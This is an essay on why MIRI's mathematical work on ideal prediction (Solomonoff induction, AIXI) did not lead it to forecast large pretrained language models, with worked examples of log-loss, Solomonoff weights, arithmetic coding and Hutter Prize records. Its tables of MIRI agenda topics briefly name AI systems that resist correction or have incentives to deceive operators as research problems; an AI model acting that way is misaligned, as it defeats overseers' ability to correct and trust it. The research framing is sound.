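# Why MIRI's theory of ideal prediction did not lead it to forecast large predictive models

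## What MIRI was, and what it is said to have missed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in January 2013, after selling its conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreeing to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). For years afterwards MIRI was best known for mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner would learn and decide. Its leaders now spend much of their effort on warning the public. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of a bestselling book arguing that superhuman AI would kill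 everyone.

Much of MIRI's mathematical work started from two ideals. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method for predicting any sequence, and AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an ideal agent that uses that method. In the 2020s, language models, which are first trained to predict text, became the most capable AI systems in the world. MIRI had spent years working with a theory of perfect prediction but had not named large trained predictors as a likely route to powerful AI.

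### Prediction as a way of training machines

A sequence predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. After "She poured the tea into the", a predictor might give "cup" a probability of 1/2, "pot" 1/4 and "sink" 1/8, and spread the remaining 1/8 over all other words. The standard penalty, called the log-loss, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the word that came next.

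| Word that comes next | Probability given | Log-loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cup | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| pot | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| sink | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The loss rises by one bit each time the probability given to what actually came next is halved. The losses add up over a text, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the predictor with the lowest total loss is the one that gave the whole text the highest probability.

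Overconfidence raises the average loss under this rule. Suppose "cup" follows the phrase half of the time, and the predictor raises its probability for "cup" from 1/2 to 15/16, cutting every other word's probability to an eighth of what it was. Its loss falls by about 0.9 bits when "cup" comes next and rises by 3 bits when any other word does, so its average loss rises by about one bit. A predictor has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies. To match them, it has to learn whatever regularities the text contains, from spelling to what people usually do with tea.

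Pretraining applies the same penalty to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage from the tokens before it. The training procedure computes the penalty, called the loss, and shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. To generate text, they draw a token according to the network's probabilities, add it to the text and run the network again.

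Developers of today's leading models first pretrain them to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and further training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more probable. The finished systems are therefore not pure predictors of human text, and many of them act as agents. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the rise of programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which came to automate software tasks hours long, to 2025. An architecture forecast is a claim about which kind of system and training method will first produce powerful AI. With hindsight, the right forecast would have included both stages of training, and a theory of prediction could at best have suggested pretraining.

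### The two agendas

MIRI published two research agendas in the relevant period. The first was Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which MIRI later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the name it is now better known by. The paper calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if the system reliably pursues beneficial goals, and it divides the work of creating one into six topics. The first four in the table below make up a part titled "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", and the other two are separate.

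| Topic | What it is about | Open problems the authors name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic world-models | Learning about a world, and pursuing goals in it, when the agent is itself a part of that world | Naturalized induction; ontology identification |
| Decision theory | What makes one available action better than another | Theory of counterfactuals; logical counterfactuals |
| Logical uncertainty | Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, because working it out takes computation | Impossible possibilities; logical priors |
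| Vingean reflection | How an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself | Vingean reflection; the Löbian obstacle |
| Error-tolerant agent designs | Agents that do not resist correction by their programmers | Corrigibility; utility indifference; domesticity |
| Value specification | How a system could learn what its operators want | Multi-level world-models; ambiguity identification; operator modeling; normative uncertainty |

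Each topic has a supporting paper, and MIRI's page *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* collects all six. It lists Soares as an author of every paper and Fallenstein as an author of four, with Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong as their co-authors on the corrigibility paper.

Prediction appears in this agenda under the first topic. Soares and Fallenstein present Solomonoff's 1964 work as an early and insightful attempt to state the problem that a learning agent faces. They then turn to the case it leaves out, the embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and is computed by that world. They add that computer intelligence is "not simply an induction problem", since an agent must also act. No topic in the table concerns a system that developers train to predict data and then put to use.

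Soares and Fallenstein also mention language when explaining which jobs people could safely leave to future machines. They remark that a capable enough automated engineer could contribute to computer vision or natural language processing even if its own sight and language were poor at first. In fact, fluent machines came first, and machine engineers followed a few years later. The remark illustrates a point about delegation and should not be read as a forecast, but it suggests that they found it natural to picture a machine engineer arriving before a fluent machine. Someone who expected language models to come first would probably have chosen another example.

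MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, came out in the summer of 2016 and lists eight topics. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2016), allocating about half of its research time to the new programme and the other half to the old one.

1. *Inductive ambiguity identification*: getting a system to notice when its training data do not settle how to classify a new case.
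2. *Robust human imitation*: training a system to imitate people engaged in difficult tasks.
3. *Informed oversight*: training a system to help its overseer judge what it has done.
4. *Generalizable environmental goals*: goals about the state of the world, as opposed to the system's own sensor readings.
5. *Conservative concepts*: concepts that leave out highly atypical examples.
6. *Impact measures*: penalties that discourage side effects.
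7. *Mild optimization*: systems that stop once they have done a job well enough.
8. *Averting instrumental incentives*: systems with no built-in reason to deceive their operators or compete with them for resources.

This agenda is the better test of what MIRI's researchers foresaw, because they wrote it with existing methods in mind. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the slides for a talk on the agenda, lists among its assumptions that future AI might closely resemble the machine learning of the time and that artificial general intelligence might come soon. Both assumptions look good a decade later. But the recent successes the slides cite as motivation are systems that caption images, play Atari games, beat a human champion at Go, and learn a visual concept from a single example. Three of the four have little to do with text, and the captioning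 system needs an image as input.

The second topic on the list comes closest to a language model. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system, much like today's chatbots, that receives a question in ordinary language and must answer as one particular person would, after training on a large collection of that person's earlier answers. For the training method they look to two techniques popular at the time, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. In a generative adversarial network, one network is trained to produce answers that a second network can't distinguish from the human's. A variational autoencoder learns to encode its examples compactly and to generate new ones from such codes. They do not propose the simpler method of training one large network on the writing of millions of people with log-loss as the penalty. Under the third topic they mention a system that learns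 to write novels from a corpus of human novels, but only as a case where an overseer might miss plagiarism.

They also doubted that imitation would go far. Taylor and colleagues thought that to copy a person working on a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of that person, which might be much harder to build than a system trained to do the engineering directly. MIRI was blunter in the announcement, saying that strict human imitation "probably isn't efficiently implementable". These passages are the closest the two agendas come to a forecast about predictors of human behaviour, and both are pessimistic. But they concern faithful imitation of an expert on a hard task, with guarantees, which is a narrower target than pretraining. A language model can fall well short of that standard and still be very useful.

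### The charge against MIRI

*Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus, contains a widely read version of the complaint. According to the essay, early thinkers about AI safety spent the 2010s arguing over three imagined designs: an agent that pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie that carries out orders and then waits for more, and an oracle that answers questions. Janus claims that language models such as GPT are none of these. That complaint is about the categories a whole field used. The complaint about MIRI in particular is sharper, because MIRI had a theory centred on prediction and did not use it to forecast what architecture AI systems would have.

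MIRI's agendas do not include the claim that developers would get most of the way to general ability by training a machine on prediction, and on little else at first. That claim is about how to build a capable machine, and it differs from the claim that a superintelligence would predict well, which MIRI's researchers never denied. The ideal agent they started from chooses its actions by predicting what will follow from them, so they could hardly have counted a poor predictor as superintelligent. Similarly, any great chess player remembers thousands of positions, but it does not follow that memorising positions is the way to become a great player.

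A research agenda lists problems that an organization wants to work on, so a missing topic is weaker evidence about its expectations than a wrong prediction would be. MIRI described the 2014 agenda as fairly agnostic about when and how advanced AI would arrive, and it treated forecasting as a separate activity. Its research page, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, has a separate "Forecasting" section on when and under what circumstances general machine intelligence will appear. The three papers listed there cover the ethics of AI, the subgoals that almost any advanced AI would have reason to adopt, and how far an AI could speed up its own improvement.

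Agnosticism is only a partial answer to the charge. Someone with no firm view of how powerful AI will arrive can still list the candidates, and anyone who took Solomonoff induction seriously had an unusual reason to include a large trained predictor. The strength of that reason depends on how much one would have to add to the theory to reach the forecast.

### Four steps from the theory to the forecast

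Getting from "there is an ideal way to predict" to "train a large network to predict human text" takes four claims.

1. **Ideal prediction suffices for intelligence.** A system that could predict any sequence as well as possible would have to find the pattern behind each one, and would thereby have the understanding that intelligence requires.
2. **A predictor is powerful by itself.** It can do important work without sitting inside an agent that has goals and picks actions. AIXI contains a perfect predictor, but a reader of the theory may well think that its power comes from what the rest of the agent does with the predictions.
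3. **Human text is adequate data.** Solomonoff induction applies to any sequence of symbols, a camera feed as much as a library, so the theory gives no special reason to pick text. One has to believe in addition that predicting what people write demands general ability.
4. **A trainable network comes close enough to the ideal.** No computer can run Solomonoff induction. The forecast needs an affordable substitute that keeps enough of its power, and the existence of an ideal does not guarantee one.

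The forecast depends on all four steps. Someone in 2014 who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should have given all four together about a 6% chance. At 80% per step, the combined chance is still only about 40%. So a person could find every step plausible and still not expect the conclusion, although even 6% is a substantial probability for a possibility that neither agenda mentions.

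## Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a rule for predicting the next symbol of any sequence, given unlimited computing power. The rule runs every possible prediction program at once. Short programs start with more weight than long ones, and weight then moves to the programs that predict best. The case for forecasting large trained predictors starts from this rule's guarantee.

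Infinitely many patterns fit any finite run of data. Legg (2008), a doctoral student of Hutter's who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, uses the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 as an example in *Machine Super Intelligence*. If the pattern is the odd numbers, the next term is 9. The formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also fits the first four terms and gives 33 as the next. Nearly everyone would bet on 9, but the data do not rule out 33. Legg cites Epicurus, who recommended keeping every hypothesis that fits, and William of Ockham, who recommended favouring the simplest. Solomonoff's rule does both, using a numerical measure of simplicity.

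### Programs as hypotheses

The rule works on sequences of bits (zeros and ones). Computers already store text, sound and video as bits, so this restricts the rule very little. A hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far and returns a probability that the next one is 1.

Yudkowsky (2021) explains the method in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, a conversation between Ashley, a sceptical computer scientist, and Blaine, an enthusiast. He wrote it in December 2015, between MIRI's two agendas, for Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* page, so it is good evidence of what he thought of the theory then. One program Blaine describes is Laplace's rule of succession. After M ones and N zeros, it gives the next 1 a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four ones and one zero it gives 5/7. Another program suits draws from a barrel that started with ten white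 balls and ten green ones. After M white and N green, it gives white a probability of (10 − M)/(20 − M − N). Each program amounts to a theory of where the data come from, so a run of white balls raises the probability of white under Laplace's rule and lowers it under the barrel program.

The probability a program assigns to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each symbol in turn. Laplace's rule gives the sequence 110 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, so the rule's total log-loss on that sequence is about 3.6 bits.

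### Weights and updating

A program of length ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a five-bit program gets 1/32. Ashley notices that if every string counted as a program, the weights would add up to more than 1, because "0", "1" and "01" alone would have weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. The usual fix is a prefix-free code, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the results until they spell a valid program. The chance of getting a particular program is 2^(−ℓ), the same as its weight. The same sequence of tosses can't produce two different programs, so the weights add up to at most 1.

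After each new bit, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit. A toy example with three programs of invented lengths shows the result after the sequence 1010.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Probability it gave to 1010 | Weight after 1010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always certain of 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin (always 1/2) | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/128 |
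| Alternates 1 and 0, with certainty | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

The alternating program started with an eighth of the fair coin's weight and now has twice the fair coin's weight. It gives the next 1 a probability of 1 and the fair coin gives it 1/2, so their weighted average is 5/6. The first program now has a weight of zero permanently, because it gave a probability of zero to something that happened.

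Solomonoff induction is the same calculation with all programs included. Write x for the sequence so far, ℓ(p) for the length of program p, and p(x) for the probability that p gave to x. The mixture's probability for x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · p(x), summed over all programs p,

and its probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

where x1 means x followed by a 1, and x0 means x followed by a 0. Some programs run forever without returning an answer, and from that point on they contribute nothing to the sum. M(x0) and M(x1) can therefore add up to less than M(x), and the division in the second formula makes the two predictions add up to 1 again.

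### The guarantee

Mathematicians call the central property of the mixture dominance. Pick any program q that predicts sequences. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them belongs to q, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x).

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

The left side is the mixture's total log-loss on x, and the right side is q's total log-loss plus q's length. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds q's by at most the length of q in bits. Normalizing the predictions so that they add up to 1 only raises the probabilities, so the bound still holds.

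The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the bound holds for every sequence and every computable rival, including rivals nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky's characters suppose that the inborn wiring of an infant's brain would fit in a program of 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits. Each time the mixture gives half as much probability as the infant to what comes next, it falls one bit further behind, but it can never be more than 600 million bits behind. Arbital's version of the argument also includes a simulation of the mathematician Terence Tao. If a petabyte were enough to specify the simulation, the mixture could fall behind it by at most a very large but fixed number of bits, however long the sequence grew.

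The guarantee is only relative to other predictors. On fair coin tosses, the mixture loses about one bit per toss, as any good predictor does, because there is no pattern to find. The guarantee is also of little use for short sequences. A handicap of 600 million bits is trivial over a lifetime of video, but it is far too large to guarantee good predictions of the next page of a book.

Solomonoff proved a second result in 1978, this time assuming that the data come from a probability distribution that a computer could calculate. Legg states the theorem in terms of K, the length in bits of the shortest program describing that distribution. The expected squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true one, summed over every step of an infinite sequence, is at most K × (ln 2)/2. For a distribution that takes 200 bits to describe, this total is at most about 69, so the mixture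 would be off by more than 0.1 on fewer than 7,000 steps, on average. The proof again relies on dominance.

### A bad start, with numbers

The dialogue also has an example of how quickly the method recovers from a bad starting point. In the example's programming language, the shortest program gives a 99% chance that the next bit is 1, regardless of the earlier bits. The program for a fair coin is 200 bits longer, so it starts with 2^(−200) times the weight. The data then turn out to be half ones and half zeros.

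The 99% program loses about 0.01 bits when a 1 comes and about 6.64 bits when a 0 comes, because it assigned the 0 a probability of only 1/100. Its average loss is about 3.33 bits per symbol. The fair-coin program loses exactly one bit per symbol, so it gains an average of about 2.33 bits per symbol on the 99% program and makes up its 200-bit disadvantage after about 86 symbols.

| Symbols seen | Loss of the 99% program | Loss of the fair coin, plus 200 bits |
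| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 40 | 133 | 240 |
| 80 | 266 | 280 |
| 86 | 286 | 286 |
| 100 | 333 | 300 |

The weight shifts abruptly to the fair coin. If these were the only two programs, the fair coin would hold about 5% of the weight after 84 symbols and about 97% after 88. After 100 symbols, it would have about 8 billion times the weight of the other program.

Yudkowsky rounds the gain to two bits per symbol and gets 100 symbols. His competing predictor is Laplace's rule, which has to learn that ones make up half of the data. Because of this, its loss over 86 symbols is about 3 bits higher than the fair coin's, which hardly changes the answer.

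### Why no computer can run it

Program length also measures how complex a piece of data is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to specify them is to list them. A string's complexity can differ a lot from how complicated it looks. The digits of π seem patternless, but a fairly short program generates them. A program that prints every possible book is also short, but one that prints a particular book has to contain enough information to pick it out. Blaine uses the book example to explain how a part of the universe can be more complex than the laws governing the whole.

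Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to run all the shorter ones and see what they print. Some of them run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. A search can keep finding shorter programs, but it can't establish that it has found the shortest.

The mixture has the same problem. One can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding each one's contribution as it arrives. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, so the running estimate may go up or down at any time. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that although the estimates eventually converge to the right value, no one can tell at any point how close they are.

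In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument showing that no method a computer can run has the same guarantee as Solomonoff induction.

1. Take any predictor that a computer can run.
2. Calculate the probabilities it gives for the next bit, and make the next bit one to which it gave a probability of 1/2 or less.
3. Repeat forever.

The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence. But the sequence is computable, because a program containing the predictor's code and a few extra lines can work out each symbol in advance. That program predicts the sequence with no loss, so the gap between its total loss and the predictor's grows without limit. Every predictor that can run on a computer therefore has some computable pattern that it will never learn, however fast the hardware or clever the design.

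People who knew the theory well did not expect a practical version soon. Legg wrote in 2008 that attempts to turn Solomonoff induction and AIXI into usable methods had produced "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". Blaine tells Ashley that modern machine learning doesn't use Solomonoff induction, because it needs an infinitely fast computer and "isn't easily approximated the way that chess is". Both remarks are about methods derived from the theory, and they leave open whether a method with other origins, such as a neural network, might come close enough to the ideal to be useful.

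### How much the choice of machine matters

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In theoretical work, the language comes from a universal machine, a computer that can run any suitably encoded program. There are infinitely many such machines, and each has its own mixture.

Universal machines can simulate one another, which limits how much their measures of complexity can differ. If a translator of c bits lets machine A run every program written for machine B, then no program needs more than c extra bits on A. If another translator of at most c bits works in the other direction, the Kolmogorov complexity of any string differs between the two machines by at most c bits, a result known as the invariance theorem. The weight of a hypothesis can then differ by a factor of at most 2^c.

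This does not help with short sequences. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) considers a run of ten zeros. In a familiar programming language, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones forever", so the method predicts another zero. But one can design a universal machine on which the second program is shorter, and with that machine the method predicts a one. Nothing in the theory explains why the familiar language is the right choice instead of this machine. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and blue if not.

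Rathmanner and Hutter reply in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that nobody has to start with a short one. A scientist with ten new observations could add everything already known to science to the start of the sequence. The sequence would then be very long, and the choice of machine would make little difference to the prediction.

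This is a good answer in most cases, but Sterkenburg points out that it depends on whether one chooses the machines or the data first. The difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed machines shrinks to zero as the data grow, but for any given data one can find two machines for which the difference is as large as one likes. Even with two fixed machines, the predictions never converge on some sequences, although the probability of getting such a sequence is zero if the data come from a computable source.

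Yudkowsky has Blaine concede that logic alone does not settle the starting weights, but Blaine argues that the method at least makes a silly choice easy to see. In the 99% program example, a 200-bit handicap prolonged the error by less than two seconds at 60 symbols per second. Prolonging it by half a year would require a machine on which the fair coin, and every other program that predicts better, took about two billion bits to write down. Ashley concludes that great confidence in a false belief is not enough to protect it from the evidence without extreme scepticism about all the alternatives.

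Neth's own objection is that two computable approximations of Solomonoff induction do not always converge with each other. Defenders of the method say that its predictions converge when critics object that it depends on the machine, and that computers can approximate it when critics object that it is uncomputable. The convergence answer fails for these approximations. Anyone who builds a real predictor has to choose some built-in assumptions, and more data may never correct a bad choice.

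### A standard for belief

Yudkowsky valued the method mainly as a standard for how to weigh beliefs. Near the end of the dialogue, Ashley asks what advice can be derived from it, and Blaine lists seventeen points. The most useful is probably that simplicity and fit can be measured in the same unit. A hypothesis's total goes up by one bit for each bit of its program, and by one bit each time it gives the observations half as much probability as a rival does. The last two columns of the table above are totals of this kind, and the better hypothesis at any moment is the one with the lower total. Solomonoff's rule therefore fixes how much better a hypothesis must fit to make up for a longer program, which people often treat as a matter of taste.

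Several of the other points correct common misuses of Ockham's razor. Blaine recalls that people once objected to the idea of distant galaxies because it multiplied the number of stars. He argues that a theory's complexity depends on the length of its rules, not the number of objects they produce, so a universe with more stars need not be less probable. He also rejects variants such as Levin search and the speed prior, which penalize programs for longer running times. Other points on the list are that one should predict with all the surviving hypotheses instead of only the best one, and that a consequence of simple, well-supported rules should not be considered less probable because it seems weird.

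The seventeen points are all advice for someone deciding what to believe, and none concerns how to build a machine. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought the method was extremely powerful. In Arbital's text, Blaine describes it as "something that eats superintelligences like potato chips". So Yudkowsky already accepted that perfect prediction would include everything an intelligent being could work out from the data. He used that idea to imagine how much a very capable mind could infer, not to guess how engineers would make one.

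Ashley's best objection comes just before the list. She says the mixture would come to give most of its weight to programs that reason well, but that this does not make it an account of good reasoning. She compares it to natural selection, which produced human beings even though population genetics doesn't explain how human intelligence works. Blaine agrees that the method "bootstraps to good epistemology rather than being all of good epistemology", where epistemology is the study of how to reason about matters of fact. His own example is the distinction between statements that are true by logic and statements that need evidence. A program inside the mixture might draw that distinction, but it is not part of Solomonoff's rule. Ashley suggests that the rule also leaves out how people build explanations from reusable parts, understand others by using their own minds as a model, and think of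 themselves as living inside the world they observe.

For someone who wants to understand reasoning, this concession exposes a gap in the theory, and Ashley takes it as a reason to look for a better one. An engineer could find it encouraging, because it means that a very simple outer rule can be enough to find programs that reason well, without anyone first understanding how they do it. Pretraining works similarly, in that the training procedure is short and the abilities are in the numbers it finds. Yudkowsky made the observation about simple outer rules in 2015, but his characters treat it as a problem for philosophy.

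### Whether the method is truly universal

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg raises the more basic objection that Solomonoff induction is not a universal method of prediction. In *Universal Prediction* (2018), he distinguishes two senses of "universal". A method is universally reliable if it does well whatever process generates the data, and universally optimal if it does not do much worse than any other method, whatever the data.

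The second meaning looks more achievable, since dominance ensures that the mixture falls behind any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount. But computable predictors seem to be the only methods anyone could ever use, and the mixture is not one of them. The mathematician Leonid Levin had tried to avoid this problem by widening the class of hypotheses from those that a computer can calculate to those that it can approach from below. The wider class contains its own mixture. However, the mixture's predictions are ratios, and a computer can't approach these ratios from below. Widening the class again does not help, since Putnam's construction works at each further level. Sterkenburg concludes that the proposal fails as a universal method because of the very argument it was supposed to overcome.

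His paper of March 2026 also questions whether the dominance result depends on simplicity. The proof requires only that every program starts with some positive weight w, and that the weights add up to no more than 1. The mixture then falls behind a program by at most −log₂ w bits, whether or not w is based on the program's length. So the theorem does not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and it can't serve as a proof of Ockham's razor. Ashley makes a similar complaint in the dialogue when she notices that one of Blaine's arguments for simplicity would work with any way of counting complications.

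Defenders can grant much of this and still value the theory as an ideal. Legg treats it as a framework that includes several established statistical methods as special cases, and considers the problem of induction close to solved apart from the uncomputability. Solomonoff called his measure a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Predictors can approximate the ideal by bounding the length and running time of the programs in the mixture. Raising these bounds as computers improve brings the predictors closer to the ideal, and they converge to the original definition as the bounds go to infinity.

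Sterkenburg answers that this gives a designer almost no guidance. Any predictor that runs on a real computer counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limits. Putnam's argument also applies to all of these approximations, so they lack the one property that made the ideal attractive. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a learning method builds in and what kind of data they suit.

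He seems to be right about guidance, and this limits what anyone could have forecast from the theorems alone. A researcher deciding which approach to pursue in 2014 could have considered neural networks, statistical models of word sequences, or programs that search directly for short programs. Each counts as an approximation to the ideal for some choice of machine. To prefer neural networks, the researcher would have needed evidence about how well they learn from real data, which Solomonoff's theory does not provide.

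## Compression as a measure of intelligence

Hutter did draw practical advice from the theory. In 2006 he offered prize money to anyone who could compress an extract of Wikipedia into a smaller file than the previous record holder, because he thought that better compressors of human knowledge would lead to general AI. This goal is much closer to predicting human text than anything in MIRI's agendas. But the programs that have won his contest look very little like today's language models, mainly because of the contest's rules.

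### Turning a predictor into a compressor

Lossless compression replaces a file with a shorter one from which a program can recover the original exactly. Arithmetic coding can use any sequence predictor to do this. Suppose a message uses only the letters A, B, C and D, and a predictor always gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the letters in proportion to their probabilities. A gets 0 to 1/2, B gets 1/2 to 3/4, C gets 3/4 to 7/8, and D gets the rest. If the message begins with A, the coder keeps A's part and divides it in the same proportions for the second letter. It repeats this for each letter, so the message ABAD takes four rounds.

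| Letter | Probability | Interval kept | Width | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 | 2 bits |
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 to 5/16 | 1/16 | 1 bit |
| D | 1/8 | 39/128 to 40/128 | 1/128 | 3 bits |

The width of the last interval is the product of the four probabilities. Seven binary digits are enough to identify an interval that wide, and here they are 0100111, which is 39/128 in binary. The obvious code for a four-letter alphabet uses two bits per letter, so these four letters would have taken eight bits.

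The decoder has the same predictor and repeats the same divisions. The number 39/128 is below 1/2, so the first letter must be A. Within A's interval it falls in the part belonging to B, so the second letter is B, and the decoder goes on like this until it has all four. (The file also has to record where the message ends.)

A letter with probability p shrinks the interval to p times its previous width and adds −log₂ p bits to the message, which is the predictor's log-loss on that letter. The compressed message is therefore as long as the predictor's total log-loss on the original text, plus at most two bits for rounding. This holds even when −log₂ p is not a whole number. A letter with a probability of 15/16 adds about 0.09 bits, so a hundred of them in a row add fewer than ten bits, whereas a code that gives each letter its own string of digits needs at least a hundred. The predictor can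 also change its probabilities after every letter, because the decoder has already recovered the earlier letters and can calculate the same new probabilities. A language model can therefore replace the fixed predictor without any other change to the method.

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no method can do better on average than a coder with the right probabilities. The smallest average number of bits is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the true probability of the text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) starts from this theorem. If the four letters occur with the frequencies above, the minimum is 1.75 bits per letter.

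One can also turn a compressor into a predictor by appending each possible next letter to the text, compressing each version, and halving a letter's probability for each extra bit its version takes. So a contest for the best lossless compressor is also a contest for the best predictor, and Kolmogorov complexity is the size of the smallest file any entrant could produce.

### The Hutter Prize

Hutter explains his reasoning on the contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Intelligence is a slippery concept, but anyone can measure the size of a file. To compress data, a program has to find regularities in it, and finding them is hard enough that many researchers do it for a living. Wikipedia is a good snapshot of what people know, so the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia would have to understand all of human knowledge. His stated aim is to encourage intelligent compressors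 "as a path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

Legg and Hutter had made a similar argument about conversation in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagined testing a compressor on a very large collection of dialogue. To do extremely well, it would have to know which replies are probable at any point in a conversation. A machine fails the Turing test, in which it tries to pass for a person, when it gives a reply that would be improbable from a human, so such a compressor would contain what is needed to pass. Legg and Hutter, who worked from the same theory as MIRI, had come close to describing a chatbot fifteen years before ChatGPT.

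An entry's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that decompresses it. If the program's size didn't count, an entrant could store the Wikipedia text inside the program and reduce the compressed file to almost nothing. The program must also run in under 50 hours with less than 10 GB of memory, on roughly one core of an ordinary processor. An entry has to beat the record by at least 1% to win, and the smallest award is now €5,000. At first the file was a 100 MB extract and the prize fund was €50,000. Hutter raised both tenfold in 2020.

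| Date | Winner | Original file | Total size in bytes | Award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 17,073,018 | €3,416 |
| May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 16,481,655 | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 15,949,688 | €1,614 |
| November 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 15,284,944 | €2,085 |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | 1 GB | 115,352,938 | €9,000 |
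| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | 1 GB | 114,156,155 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | 1 GB | 112,578,322 | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 1 GB | 110,793,128 | €7,950 |

The eight awards total €37,895. The 2024 record of 110,793,128 bytes for a billion bytes of text works out to about 0.886 bits per byte, compared with 8 in the uncompressed file. A predictor of negligible size would match this result if it gave the correct next byte a probability of about 54% every time, which corresponds to a loss of 0.886 bits.

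Orav and Knoll's *fx2-cmix* (2024) shows how the winning programs work. Their compressor is 441,463 bytes long and uses no graphics processor. It runs 461 small predictive models side by side and blends their predictions, adjusting the blend as it goes. Much of the gain over the previous record came from rules about English that Orav and Knoll wrote by hand. One routine sorts words into types such as articles and conjunctions. The program keeps several parallel records of the recent words, leaving certain types out of some of them, and predicts the next byte from all of these records. Orav and Knoll also rearranged the Wikipedia articles so that similar ones come one after another. They found a good order using a large neural network, which they ran beforehand and did not have to submit. This was the only way a large model helped to set the record.

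### What MIRI's authors wrote about compression

Yudkowsky knew the connection between compression and induction well. In his 2007 essay *Occam's Razor*, he described a method called minimum message length as nearly equivalent to Solomonoff induction. In this method, a sender transmits a description of a code, then the data written in that code, and the best explanation is the one with the shortest total message. The totals in his 2015 dialogue, program length plus log-loss, are the same sum. Hutter's judges also measure this sum when they add the size of a compressed file to the size of its decompressor.

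Yudkowsky used the sum to judge explanations, while Hutter used it to set engineers a task. The Prize is Hutter's own project, and he sponsors it. None of the fourteen topics in MIRI's two agendas is about compression.

Judging from the dates in the table, more attention to the Prize would probably not have changed MIRI's expectations much. Rhatushnyak won in May 2009, and nobody won again until he did in November 2017, with a program from the same family. MIRI published both agendas during this gap, the longest in the contest's history. Someone who checked on the "compression is intelligence" programme in 2015 would have found a stalled contest and no sign that it was about to produce a machine that could hold a conversation.

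### Why the rules exclude large models

Even a perfect predictor could not beat the current record if its own file were larger than about 110 MB. The smallest version of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). At two bytes each, they take up 248 MB, more than twice that limit.

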